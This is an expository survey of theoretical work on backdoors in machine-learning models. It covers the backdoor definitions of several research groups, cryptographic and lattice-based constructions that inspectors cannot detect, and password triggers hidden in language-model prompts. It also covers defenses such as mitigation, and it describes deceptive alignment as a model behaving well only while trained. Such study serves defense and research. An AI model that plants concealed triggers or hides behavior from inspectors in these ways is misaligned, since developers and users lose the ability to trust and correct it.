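# Formal backdoor games and removing hidden behaviors without detecting them

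## What is a backdoor game, and what counts as winning it?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a change to a machine-learning model that leaves its behavior normal on almost every input but alters it on inputs that carry a trigger. The trigger may be one particular input or a pattern that can appear in many. An attacker who plants a backdoor can deliver a model that passes the buyer's tests and still control what it does when the trigger appears. A backdoor game is a mathematical version of the contest between this attacker and a defender, who receives the suspect model and wants to use it safely. The rules define what each player may choose, see and compute, and what the defender must achieve, so that one can prove which side can win.

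### A tax office buys a model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine that the US tax authority, the IRS, wants a model to screen tax filings. Human auditors will examine the filings that the model flags as possible fraud, and the IRS will approve the rest without review. The IRS lacks the expertise to build such a model, so it hires a company called Eve, which delivers one that judges 90% of randomly sampled filings correctly. In one version of the story, Eve has also built the model to pass every filing from a secret list of favored people and flag filings from a list of enemies. In another, Eve has built it so that any filing will pass with the right tiny alteration, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street". Finding that alteration takes a secret key that only Eve holds, and Eve sells the service to tax evaders.

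The IRS can check the 90% figure by testing the model on filings whose true status it knows, but it would learn very little about rare behavior this way. If the model misbehaves on one ordinary filing in a million, a test on ten thousand random filings has about a 99% chance of missing every such case. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, a notice from the research agency of the US intelligence services, explains that attackers want triggers to be rare because a trigger that was common in normal use would disrupt the model's usual work and make people suspicious.

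The standard measure of rarity is the disagreement rate ε, the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored model and the clean model (the original, without the backdoor) give different answers. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses this rate in its definition of a backdoor. For a clean model f, a backdoored model f* and a trigger x*, the definition requires that f*(x) ≠ f(x) with probability at most ε when x is an ordinary random input, and that f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

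Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a broader definition that mentions neither a trigger nor a particular clean model. They define a backdoor as any procedure by which an adversary picks one function from the many that would screen tax filings with an acceptable error rate. The two definitions can give different results, because two models that are each right on 90% of filings may disagree on as many as 20% if they err on different ones. The definitions also differ in what a defender can verify. The IRS can estimate a model's error rate from a modest number of labeled filings, but it cannot measure disagreement with a clean model that only Eve has seen.

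### Why theorists wrote games

Researchers first studied backdoors by experiment, and the advantage repeatedly shifted between attackers and defenders. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that deliberately set the two sides against each other. Contestants trained 200 small digit-reading networks with backdoors, each of which had to respond to its trigger more than 97% of the time, and tried to evade three existing detectors. The organizers scored each detector by the probability that it gives a random backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The best of the three detectors scored 94.1% against ordinary backdoors but only 52.6% against the networks of one team, NJUST. The organizers then used NJUST's method to produce 1,000 new networks, half of them backdoored.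 When they invited contestants to identify the backdoored ones, two teams scored 100%.

Later detectors can catch backdoors that at first seemed undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) blames this cat-and-mouse pattern on missing definitions. Earlier researchers had called a backdoor undetectable in a colloquial sense, often because the detectors of the day failed on it. An adequate definition has to cover every detector of some stated kind, including those that nobody has invented yet. No finite set of experiments can show that a backdoor evades all of them, but a proof can. However, a proof holds only under the rules of its game, so a guarantee is of little use if those rules restrict the attacker unrealistically.

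In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarize TrojAI, a multi-year US government program that ran contests in detecting and later in repairing backdoored models. They report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance, and that defenses for large language models lag behind the attacks.

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, are interested in backdoors because they worry about deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it reasons that it is in training, and behaves differently when it finds clues that training is over. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did their work, compares this to a backdoor.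 A model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the clean model, the deceptively aligned model to the backdoored one, and the clue that sets off the bad behavior to the trigger. Ordinary training takes the place of the human attacker. ARC concedes that the analogy is flawed, but in both cases a defender faces a model that looks fine on ordinary inputs and may behave badly on others.

### What the rules have to settle

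The designer of a backdoor game must decide who picks the distribution of ordinary inputs, the clean model and the trigger, and in what order. They must also decide what each player sees and how much computation each may use.

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker knows the defender's method in advance and first chooses the distribution and the clean model. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. After seeing the trigger, the attacker builds a backdoored model that gives the wrong answer on it while keeping the disagreement rate at or below ε. The defender then receives, with equal probability, either the clean model with a fresh random input or the backdoored model with the trigger. The defender must accept the first pair and reject the second. Guessing wins half the time, so a useful defense has to do clearly better.

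Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues almost reverse who chooses what. Nature supplies the filings and their true labels, and Eve chooses both the model and the filing to attack. The table compares these two games with the one that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues defined in 2022.

| | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the ordinary inputs | The client's task | The attacker | Nature |
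| Source of the trigger | The attacker, whose secret key turns any input into a trigger | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender gets | The model, either in full or only to query | The full model, one input, and random inputs with the model's answers | Queries to the model and, in some versions, correctly labeled examples |
| Limit on the defender's computing | Polynomial time | None in one version, polynomial time in another | Must cost less than training a new model |
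| How the defender wins | Telling a backdoored model from an honestly trained one | Telling a trigger from an ordinary input | Giving accurate answers that the attacker's choices do not influence |

### Three things a defender might want

The last row of the table contains three different goals. In model-level detection, the IRS tries to decide whether Eve's model is backdoored before any particular filing arrives. In input-level detection, the IRS tries to decide whether a filing it has received is a trigger for the model it is running. ARC calls these static and dynamic detection. Mitigation means getting safe outputs from a suspect model without having to decide whether it is backdoored. A global mitigator produces a whole clean model, whereas a local mitigator produces a safe answer for one input at a time, which can take much less computation. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare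 mitigation to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

Other defenses can still work when model-level detection fails. Suppose Eve uses the address trick and no test available to the IRS can tell her model from an honest one. The IRS could still rewrite every address in a single postal format before the model reads the filing. This removes the spelling that the tax evader paid for, so the model judges the filing on its contents, provided the standard spelling is not itself a trigger. This is local mitigation, and the IRS can do it without learning whether Eve cheated. To catch the evaders as well, the IRS can run the model on both versions of the address and call an auditor whenever the two answers differ, which is input-level detection. A difference is also evidence against the model, but the IRS gets it only after somebody has tried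 to use the backdoor.

This toy defense works because the IRS happened to guess where the trigger is. It would fail if the trigger were a secret list of names. Theorists want defenses that don't depend on such a guess, so they have to define precisely what a safe answer is.

If a model has only two possible answers, detecting a trigger also reveals the clean model's answer, which must be the opposite of the suspect model's. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues set a weaker requirement. Their mitigator must behave like a canonical model, meaning one drawn from a distribution that the task and the defender fix without regard to the suspect model. A canonical model may well be wrong about a given tax evader because honestly trained models make mistakes, but not because Eve singled that person out. They also require mitigation to use fewer resources than training a new model, since the IRS could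 always discard Eve's model and train its own.

The TrojAI program moved in the same direction for practical reasons. According to Reese and colleagues, it began with model-level detection because many organizations acquire finished models with little or no visibility into the training data. It added mitigation in its second phase, which began in 2022, because discarding a valuable model after finding a backdoor was often impractical.

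### Notions from learning theory and cryptography

A defender with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the answers, as the IRS would if Eve kept the model on its own servers. A defender with white-box access has the model's every parameter and line of code. It can run the model on any input, so it can do whatever a black-box defender can.

A defender may try to learn from examples what an honest model would have said. PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is learning theory's standard account of when this is possible. A PAC learner sees random inputs with their correct labels and must, with high probability, produce a function that errs on only a small share of new inputs. Suppose the true rule flags every filing whose deductions exceed some unknown amount. The learner can place its cutoff anywhere between the largest amount it saw pass and the smallest it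 saw flagged. With more examples, a smaller share of new filings usually falls in that gap.

The number of examples a learner needs depends mainly on the VC dimension of the class of functions it is choosing from, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Cutoff rules have VC dimension 1 because they can flag or pass any single filing, but no cutoff flags the smaller of two deductions and passes the larger. Rules that flag everything between a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2 because they can label two filings in all four ways, but cannot flag the smallest and largest of three deductions while passing the middle one. ARC notes that the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

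An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, where n is the length of the input. Theorists use "efficient" to mean "polynomial time". For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps finishes after 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many to finish in practice. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n, as 1/2ⁿ does.

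Two ways of producing an object are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test accepts their outputs with the same probability, up to a negligible difference. For example, a good generator can stretch a random 100-bit seed into a 200-bit string that is computationally indistinguishable from 200 random bits. A tester with unlimited time could tell the two apart by running the generator on all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds and checking whether the string appears, because a truly random string almost never would. An efficient tester can't try that many seeds. In a backdoor game, the objects are entire models, one honestly trained and one backdoored.

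A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, an ordinary computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows an efficient way for it to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, so theorems that rely on them assume they exist.

Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function. A pseudorandom function has a short secret key, and no efficient observer without the key can tell its outputs from coin tosses, even after requesting outputs on inputs of the observer's choice. Instead of using a written list of favored taxpayers, Eve could have the model apply such a function to each name and pass anyone whose output starts with twenty zeros. About one name in a million would qualify, and an outsider who can only query the model would have no better way to find those names than trying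 them one by one. An IRS with white-box access could inspect the model and read the key, which the model has to contain in some form, unless Eve can disguise it.

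## Can a backdoor be hidden from someone who inspects the whole model?

If the IRS can open Eve's model and read her key, it can check any name against her secret list. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that Eve can give any model a better backdoor, which an inspector may notice but cannot use. They also proved that, for some simple networks, she can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector will notice, even with access to every weight.

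In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a model and returns it along with a secret key. The second takes an input and the key and returns a slightly altered input, to which the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable relative to some honest training method if Eve's models are computationally indistinguishable from that method's. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably lower a model's accuracy. The choice of honest method matters because an IRS that expected an ordinary network will still be suspicious if Eve's only resembles some other bizarre network.

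### A lock that anyone may examine

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues begin with a crude backdoor. Eve divides the bits of each input into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. The model checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of ones. If all n results match Eve's string, one further bit of the input determines the answer. An ordinary input matches with probability 1/2ⁿ. Eve can make any input match by flipping at most one bit per group, but anyone who reads the model can see the string and do the same.

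A digital signature removes this weakness. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Eve's model treats each filing as a message w, a single bit y and an n-bit space for a signature. For the space, Eve might use digits that no auditor cares about, such as the cents in each amount. The model outputs y if the space holds a valid signature on w and y, and otherwise outputs the clean model's answer. To sell a pass, Eve sets y to "pass", signs w and y, and writes the signature into the space, which changes at most n + 1 bits of the filing.

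The two models agree on every filing that lacks a valid signature, so any efficient way to find a disagreement would also be an efficient way to forge a signature, which the security of the scheme rules out. Choosing queries more carefully doesn't help, because an efficient tester can expect to see only the clean model's answers. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, since cryptographers can build a signature scheme from any one-way function.

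An inspector with white-box access can find the signature check and conclude that the model has a backdoor, but cannot produce a trigger, because the model contains only the public key. Watching Eve's customers doesn't help either, since each signature is valid for only one filing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this property non-replicability. They also show how to write the check as a four-layer network, which might pass for a trained one, but they could not prove that it would.

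### Tampering only with the random numbers

Eve can hide the backdoor from a white-box inspector by exploiting the random numbers that training uses. The main example is random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit i has a random shift bᵢ and a vector gᵢ of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Given an input x, the unit outputs cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)), where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Training leaves these units fixed and chooses only the weight given to each one. The sign of the weighted sum is the model's answer.

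Eve follows this method on the right data, except when she draws the random vectors. She picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is extremely close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −0.5. Adding s to any input then shifts each cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half turn, which reverses its sign. A unit that gave 0.8 now gives −0.8. The sum therefore changes sign, and so does the answer, unless the sum was almost zero.

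An inspector would have to notice that the vectors gᵢ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction s. Theorists call such distributions "Gaussian pancakes". In every other direction, the vectors follow an ordinary Gaussian distribution. With hundreds of dimensions, finding the special direction appears to be very hard. An efficient way to find it would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the length of the shortest step between grid points, and the other is to find a full set of nearly shortest steps in independent directions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues assume that at least one of these problems has no efficient quantum algorithm that works on every lattice. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

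They sketch a similar construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The network averages the units' outputs and compares the average with a threshold. Eve draws the random weights with slightly more variation along one secret direction that involves few coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads out the values entering the units, which raises their average output and can push the network over the threshold. This backdoor can only turn a negative answer into a positive one.

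Detecting the extra variation is a problem called sparse PCA. Its assumed hardness comes from the planted clique conjecture, which concerns random networks of n people in which each pair is connected with probability one half. According to the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell whether someone has then connected all members of a group much smaller than √n to each other.

Both white-box guarantees hold even if Eve reveals the training data and the random numbers she used. A cryptographic proof that she ran the right algorithm on the right data would not expose her unless it also showed where the random numbers came from. However, these backdoors are easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after Eve alters it can subtract the original from the altered version to recover what she added.

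The results also limit anyone's ability to certify that a model has no adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model err. Suppose a future training method produced models with no adversarial examples. If Eve could plant a backdoor that was undetectable relative to that method, her model would have an adversarial example for every input, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a perfectly robust model.

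Networks with a single hidden layer of random units are far simpler than the ones in common use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA approach to already-trained image classifiers. The weights of such a classifier follow no known random distribution, so the method first adds random noise to create one. The paper's theorem concerns whether an inspector can tell a backdoored model from a clean model with similar noise. An inspector who has the original weights would see that they had changed, but not whether the change was more than noise.

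In tests on the CIFAR-10 image set, triggers succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network, while accuracy fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than chance across nine combinations of network and dataset. The loss of accuracy matters for the guarantee because anyone can measure it, and a drop of 8 points would itself expose the backdoor unless the noise alone lowers the clean models' accuracy by about as much.

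### Backdoors that unlimited computing power would miss

A tester with unlimited time could defeat all of these white-box constructions by trying every possible secret direction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a backdoor that even this tester would usually miss. It works in networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

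- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix A, which compresses n numbers into a much smaller number m. The entries of A come from a normal distribution, and training leaves them alone.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither pull nearby points far apart nor push distant points together.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

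Engineers use random compression, and some try to make networks more robust by limiting how far they can stretch distances. The second condition is still a serious restriction because it forbids any further compression after the first layer. An ordinary classifier that reduces its input to ten class scores would usually violate it.

The backdoor is also unusual because it lets Eve change the input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. Theorists call the original and altered inputs a collision. Eve's key is a vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1, and she arranges for Az to be almost zero. For any input x, the first layer then gives nearly the same result for x + z as for x, and the later layers cannot magnify the tiny difference. For example, if a row of A has the entries 0.3, −1.2, 0.5 and 0.4, they add up to zero, so adding 1 to all four input numbers leaves that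 row's output unchanged. Eve needs the outputs of all m rows to stay almost unchanged at once. She could use collisions to get an altered input past a system that should detect the change.

To plant the key, Eve picks z first and then draws each row at random from those whose inner product with z is almost zero. This slightly favors matrices with many possible keys, because Eve can arrive at them in more ways. If every matrix had the same number of possible keys, her matrices would follow exactly the honest distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little, relative to its average, when m is large but much smaller than n.

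Total variation distance measures the remaining difference. It is the largest gap that any test can achieve between its chance of accepting an honest model and its chance of accepting a backdoored one. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the distance is about √(m/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives a distance of roughly 0.1. A tester equally likely to receive either kind of model would then guess right at most about 55% of the time, even with unlimited computation.

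A simple test comes close to this limit by summing the squares of the matrix's mn entries. Forcing Az to be almost zero removes a little of the matrix's randomness, which lowers the average sum from mn to about mn − m. The test has an advantage of about √(m/n), which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. If Eve sold many models with planted matrices, a defender who could examine them all could combine the evidence.

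### How much the key is worth

An undetectable backdoor is of little use to Eve if other people can do the same thing without her key. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define a backdoor's strength as the smallest difference in output that any efficient outsider can achieve with any pair of distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that Eve ever gets when she adds z. If this ratio is above one, the key lets Eve bring two outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can.

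For their backdoor, the ratio is at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), leaving out constants and some small factors. The number β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The numerator comes from Eve's choice of n signs, which must cancel m sums at once, leaving n/m signs for each sum. Each additional sign doubles the number of combinations and so roughly halves the smallest remainder she can expect. When 10,000 numbers (n) become 100 (m), 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, so the ratio is roughly 10²⁷/β. The ratio can be much smaller in deep networks, because a common type of unit, the leaky ReLU with its usual setting, can multiply β by 100 in each layer.

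The limit on outsiders again assumes that worst-case lattice problems are hard. If they are, no efficient algorithm given A can find a nonzero vector, with whole-number entries of moderate size, that A shrinks nearly as much as it shrinks z.

Bogdanov and colleagues use this measure to criticize the lattice-based white-box backdoor of 2022. They write that its strength is below one, so an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and give no derivation. The criticism does not affect the 2022 proof, which shows only that nobody can efficiently tell the backdoored model from an honest one. But if the criticism is right, Eve's key is worth little to a tax evader who has a copy of the model and could find stronger adversarial examples without her.

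Bogdanov and colleagues tested their own backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grayscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get similar lists. A simple classifier that read these embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. They then added a scaled-up copy of z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another random ankle boot's embedding was. To keep the altered pixels within range, they had to make all the pictures grayer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

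The theorem gives almost no guarantee for a network this small. Its first layer compresses 784 numbers into 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is only about 8. The demonstration shows that such a network can learn something useful and that adding z works as intended, but not that the backdoor is statistically undetectable at that size.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tested single matrices that compressed 100 numbers into 10, 20 or 30. The planted vector gave outputs of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest outputs that three algorithms found without the key had lengths between 0.03 and 0.13. The researchers put the backdoor's strength at roughly a billion. But to make the backdoors this strong, they made Az so small that an honest matrix would almost never have a matching vector. A tester with unlimited time could therefore identify the planted matrices by searching through every z.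 Efficient testers may still be unable to identify them, but nobody has proved this.

### Collisions that nobody planted

If Eve's matrices are almost indistinguishable from honest ones, honest matrices must usually have vectors like z too. A counting argument gives the same result. There are 2ⁿ possible sign vectors, and when n is much larger than m, that is enough for some of them to make all m sums almost cancel by chance.

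Engineers use random compression because it tends to preserve distances. In 1984 Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved that a random projection approximately preserves the distances within any fixed set of points, provided the set is at most exponentially large in m. The set of all possible whole-number inputs is far larger, so some inputs can shrink drastically. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard these inputs are to find. The greatest possible shrinkage grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m, but the shrinkage achieved by the paper's efficient algorithm grows only with the ratio's square root. The paper also gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better, including a proof that relies on the usual lattice assumptions.

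An honestly trained network that meets the three conditions therefore contains collisions that nobody, including its maker, can efficiently find. An auditor who proved that a network has a collision would learn nothing about whether somebody planted it. The main difference between Eve's network and an honest one is that she knows where a collision is, because she chose z before the matrix. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest trainer could use the same knowledge to prove ownership of a model.

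### Asking whether any trigger exists

An auditor might ignore how a model was made and ask only whether some trigger works on it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) analyzes a version of this question for ReLU networks. The auditor knows where on an image the trigger patch would go, which pixel values it could use and which class the attacker wants. The auditor must then decide whether any single patch makes the network output that class for every image carrying it.

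Such exists-for-all questions seem harder than ordinary search problems, in which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. An auditor who was given the right patch would still have to confirm that it works on every possible image. Wurm proves that the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any exists-for-all question whose innermost condition is easy to check. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The patch sets some of the formula's variables, the rest of the image sets the others, and the network outputs the attacker's class whenever the formula is false. A patch therefore works exactly when the values it sets make the formula false for all values of the other variables.

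Certifying robustness is one level easier than settling the trigger question, because it only requires checking whether all inputs in some region get the right answer. If a widely held belief in complexity theory is correct, no procedure can always settle the trigger question with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness checker.

The proof requires a finite list of allowed pixel values. If the patch can contain any real number, it can set a variable to one half, which the network treats as neither true nor false. Wurm gives an example in which this makes a network appear to have a trigger although no patch made of allowed values works. Some practical detectors search over continuous values, and Wurm suggests this may be why they sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. Whether the problem is equally hard with real numbers remains open.

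Wurm notes that this result and the 2022 theorems do not imply each other. The complexity result concerns the hardest networks anyone could construct, and typical ones may be easy to check. The 2022 theorems concern networks that Eve can produce at random, but only with particular constructions.

### What a defender can still do

All of these undetectability results concern model-level detection, so they don't rule out input-level detection or mitigation. If the IRS can read a model with the signature backdoor, it can run Eve's signature check on every filing and reject any that pass. If the signature is in the cents, rounding every amount to whole dollars destroys it, much as the standard postal format defeated the address trick.

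Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a client could guard against backdoors that rely on tampered random numbers by supplying the numbers or generating them jointly with the vendor. Training doesn't change the random first layer in these constructions, so the IRS could compare Eve's first layer with the numbers it gave her. The same precaution would stop Eve from planting a collision, because she has to choose z before the matrix. But this only works if the client knows how the vendor should train the model, and the IRS hired Eve because it lacked that knowledge.

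Continuing to train a suspect model is a less reliable remedy. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to protect any network's behavior from further training by combining three copies of the network and taking a majority vote. A small change to any one weight affects only one copy, so it never changes the result. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight according to the effect of a small change to it, so it leaves these weights unchanged. A white-box inspector would notice the three copies, and it is unknown whether the white-box undetectable backdoors can also survive further training. In experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, further training weakened their backdoor much more in some networks than in others. They conclude that researchers should look for ways to neutralize backdoors without identifying them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proposed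 doing this by averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of each input.

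## Can such backdoors be built into transformers and language models?

The white-box backdoors of 2022 need a layer of random numbers that training never changes. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, normally have no such layer because training adjusts the weights in every layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works for any architecture. It assumes that even honest vendors scramble each model before delivering it, and the scrambling hides whether a dishonest vendor added a backdoor first.

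### Scrambling a program without changing its answers

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but is very hard to understand. Kalavasis and colleagues use a precise version called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. It applies to Boolean circuits, which are programs made of AND, OR and NOT gates that act on bits. An efficient randomized procedure is an indistinguishability obfuscator if it meets two conditions:

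- The obfuscated circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
- If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable.

Suppose one program reads a whole number and always answers "pass". Another answers "flag" if the square of the number is exactly 2, and "pass" otherwise. No whole number has a square of 2, so the two programs always agree, but anyone who reads their code can see that only the second contains a check. If a programmer pads the shorter program with useless steps until the sizes match and then obfuscates both, no efficient inspector can tell which is which. The definition does not cover programs that disagree on some input.

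Nobody has proved unconditionally that such obfuscators exist. Kalavasis and colleagues point to a 2021 result that derives them from more established cryptographic assumptions.

### From network to circuit and back

The honest vendor trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the circuit reads the first k binary digits of each. If the network's output changes at most L times as fast as its input, the circuit's output differs from the network's by at most L/2ᵏ. With L = 100 and k = 20, this error is below 0.0001. Converting back adds another small error, and both conversions take polynomial time.

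Eve follows the same steps but plants a backdoor in the circuit before obfuscating it. The leading digits of the input determine the normal answer, and the trailing digits can hold a password and a digital signature. Eve picks a random 100-bit seed as the password, stretches it to 200 bits with a pseudorandom generator, and stores only the 200-bit string in the circuit. The circuit runs the generator on the password digits of each input. If the result matches the stored string and the signature on the leading digits is valid, the circuit gives the answer Eve wants. Otherwise it gives the normal answer.

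An inspector can't detect this. If the stored string were replaced with 200 truly random bits, no efficient inspector would notice, but almost certainly no seed would produce the new string. The password check could then never succeed, like the check for a square of 2, and the circuit would always give the normal answer. Indistinguishability obfuscation would therefore make this modified circuit look like an honest circuit padded to the same size. Eve's real circuit must look honest too, or an inspector could tell pseudorandom strings from random ones. Converting the circuits back into networks gives the inspector no new information, because anyone can do the conversion.

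Kalavasis and colleagues explain why using the solution to a hard logic puzzle as the password would not work as well. Theorists believe no efficient algorithm solves every such puzzle, but that doesn't make any particular puzzle hard, because for each solvable puzzle there is a simple test that already contains the solution. Eve needs a way to draw random puzzles that are hard on average, and the generator provides one.

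The signature prevents anyone who sees one altered filing from reusing the password on others. This makes the backdoor non-replicable as well as white-box undetectable, a combination that neither of the 2022 constructions for random layers achieves. Eve can also make the required change to each input number as small as she likes by using digits further to the right.

### Hiding a password in a prompt

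Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words and have no trailing digits to alter. Eve therefore needs steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that she has one function that hides a string of bits in any prompt and another that recovers it. They don't build these functions, but they use spelling to illustrate how such hiding could work. The correct spelling of a word could stand for 0 and a common typo for 1. In this crude version, a random 100-bit password would require 100 suitable words, and a reader would surely notice that about half of them were misspelled.

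Eve's delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the password switches it from the first to the second. If the hiding functions, one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation all exist, no efficient inspector can distinguish this model from an obfuscated honest one. However, the language-model version has no signature, so anyone who recovers the password from one prompt can hide it in another. Signing requires clearly separating an input's content from the space for the signature, and Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how to do this in text.

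The theorem covers transformers because a circuit can simulate any network. But Eve would deliver a network that simulates an obfuscated circuit, and a customer who ordered an ordinary transformer could see that it wasn't one.

### Would an honest vendor obfuscate a model?

The main weakness of the guarantee is that the proof compares Eve's model only with honest models that have gone through the same obfuscation. If honest vendors deliver ordinary networks, the IRS can refuse any obfuscated model. Bogdanov and colleagues make a similar objection, calling the obfuscated honest models more contrived than the ones in their own construction.

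Kalavasis and colleagues answer that vendors have good reasons to obfuscate. A model's weights can reveal a company's methods and parts of its training data. If the obfuscation succeeded, customers could run the model on their own computers and learn no more than they could by querying it. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code while keeping the source code private. They concede that obfuscation does not stop attacks that extract private data from a model's answers.

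This answer explains why obfuscated models might become normal, but it doesn't show that they are normal now. It also describes a stronger kind of obfuscation than the theorem uses. The theorem's indistinguishability obfuscation hides which of several equivalent programs the vendor started from, but it does not guarantee in general that the code reveals nothing beyond its outputs.

The other major objection is the amount of computation the obfuscation requires. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions "purely theoretical". They suggest looking for practical versions that use heuristic obfuscation, which has no comparable proof, and ask whether weaker cryptographic tools would be enough.

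Cryptographers are still trying to reduce the computation that obfuscation requires. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one bottleneck in building an obfuscator, but a decryption step still takes the most computation. The project page for PSE's *Machina iO*, which aims to make obfuscation practical, lists its roadmap as 10% complete. Obfuscating a large language model is a much more distant goal.

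Even an undetectable backdoor of this kind may be easy to neutralize. Kalavasis and colleagues note that a defender could add noise to the input, which would scramble the trailing digits, or have another language model correct the typos in a prompt. They say attackers could modify the backdoor to survive such fixes, but do not present a modified version. Christiano and colleagues instead use obfuscation to show that an efficient defender cannot always catch triggers at run time.

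### Triggers that nobody else can find

In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues pursue a different guarantee for transformers. A backdoor is unelicitable if nobody without the key can efficiently produce a trigger. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues describe this guarantee in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) as holding against any polynomial-time adversary, even one with white-box access.

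A model could apply a one-way function to part of each prompt and misbehave if the result equals a stored value. An inspector could read the stored value but could not efficiently find a prompt that produces it.

A backdoor is undetectable if no one can tell that it exists, and a backdoor can be undetectable without being unelicitable, or the reverse. The signature backdoor of 2022 is unelicitable because an inspector cannot forge a signature, but it is not white-box undetectable because the inspector can see the signature check. The random Fourier features backdoor is white-box undetectable, but if Bogdanov and colleagues are right, outsiders can find adversarial examples at least as strong as Eve's without her key.

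Eggen and colleagues report that the backdoor of Draguns and colleagues is not white-box undetectable. Its weights contain cryptographic functions that a program compiled directly into transformer modules. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a working cryptographic function, so finding one would be strong evidence of tampering.

Unelicitability still matters to developers who test a language model by searching for prompts that make it misbehave. They cannot expect this search to find the trigger, even if they use the weights to guide it. But a developer who recognized the cryptographic module could remove it without knowing the trigger.

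An attacker would also need a way to install the module. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) classifies the backdoor of Draguns and colleagues as a direct edit to the weights, which requires much more control than adding mislabeled examples to the training data. This doesn't settle whether ordinary training could produce anything similar.

### Backdoors in ordinary image classifiers

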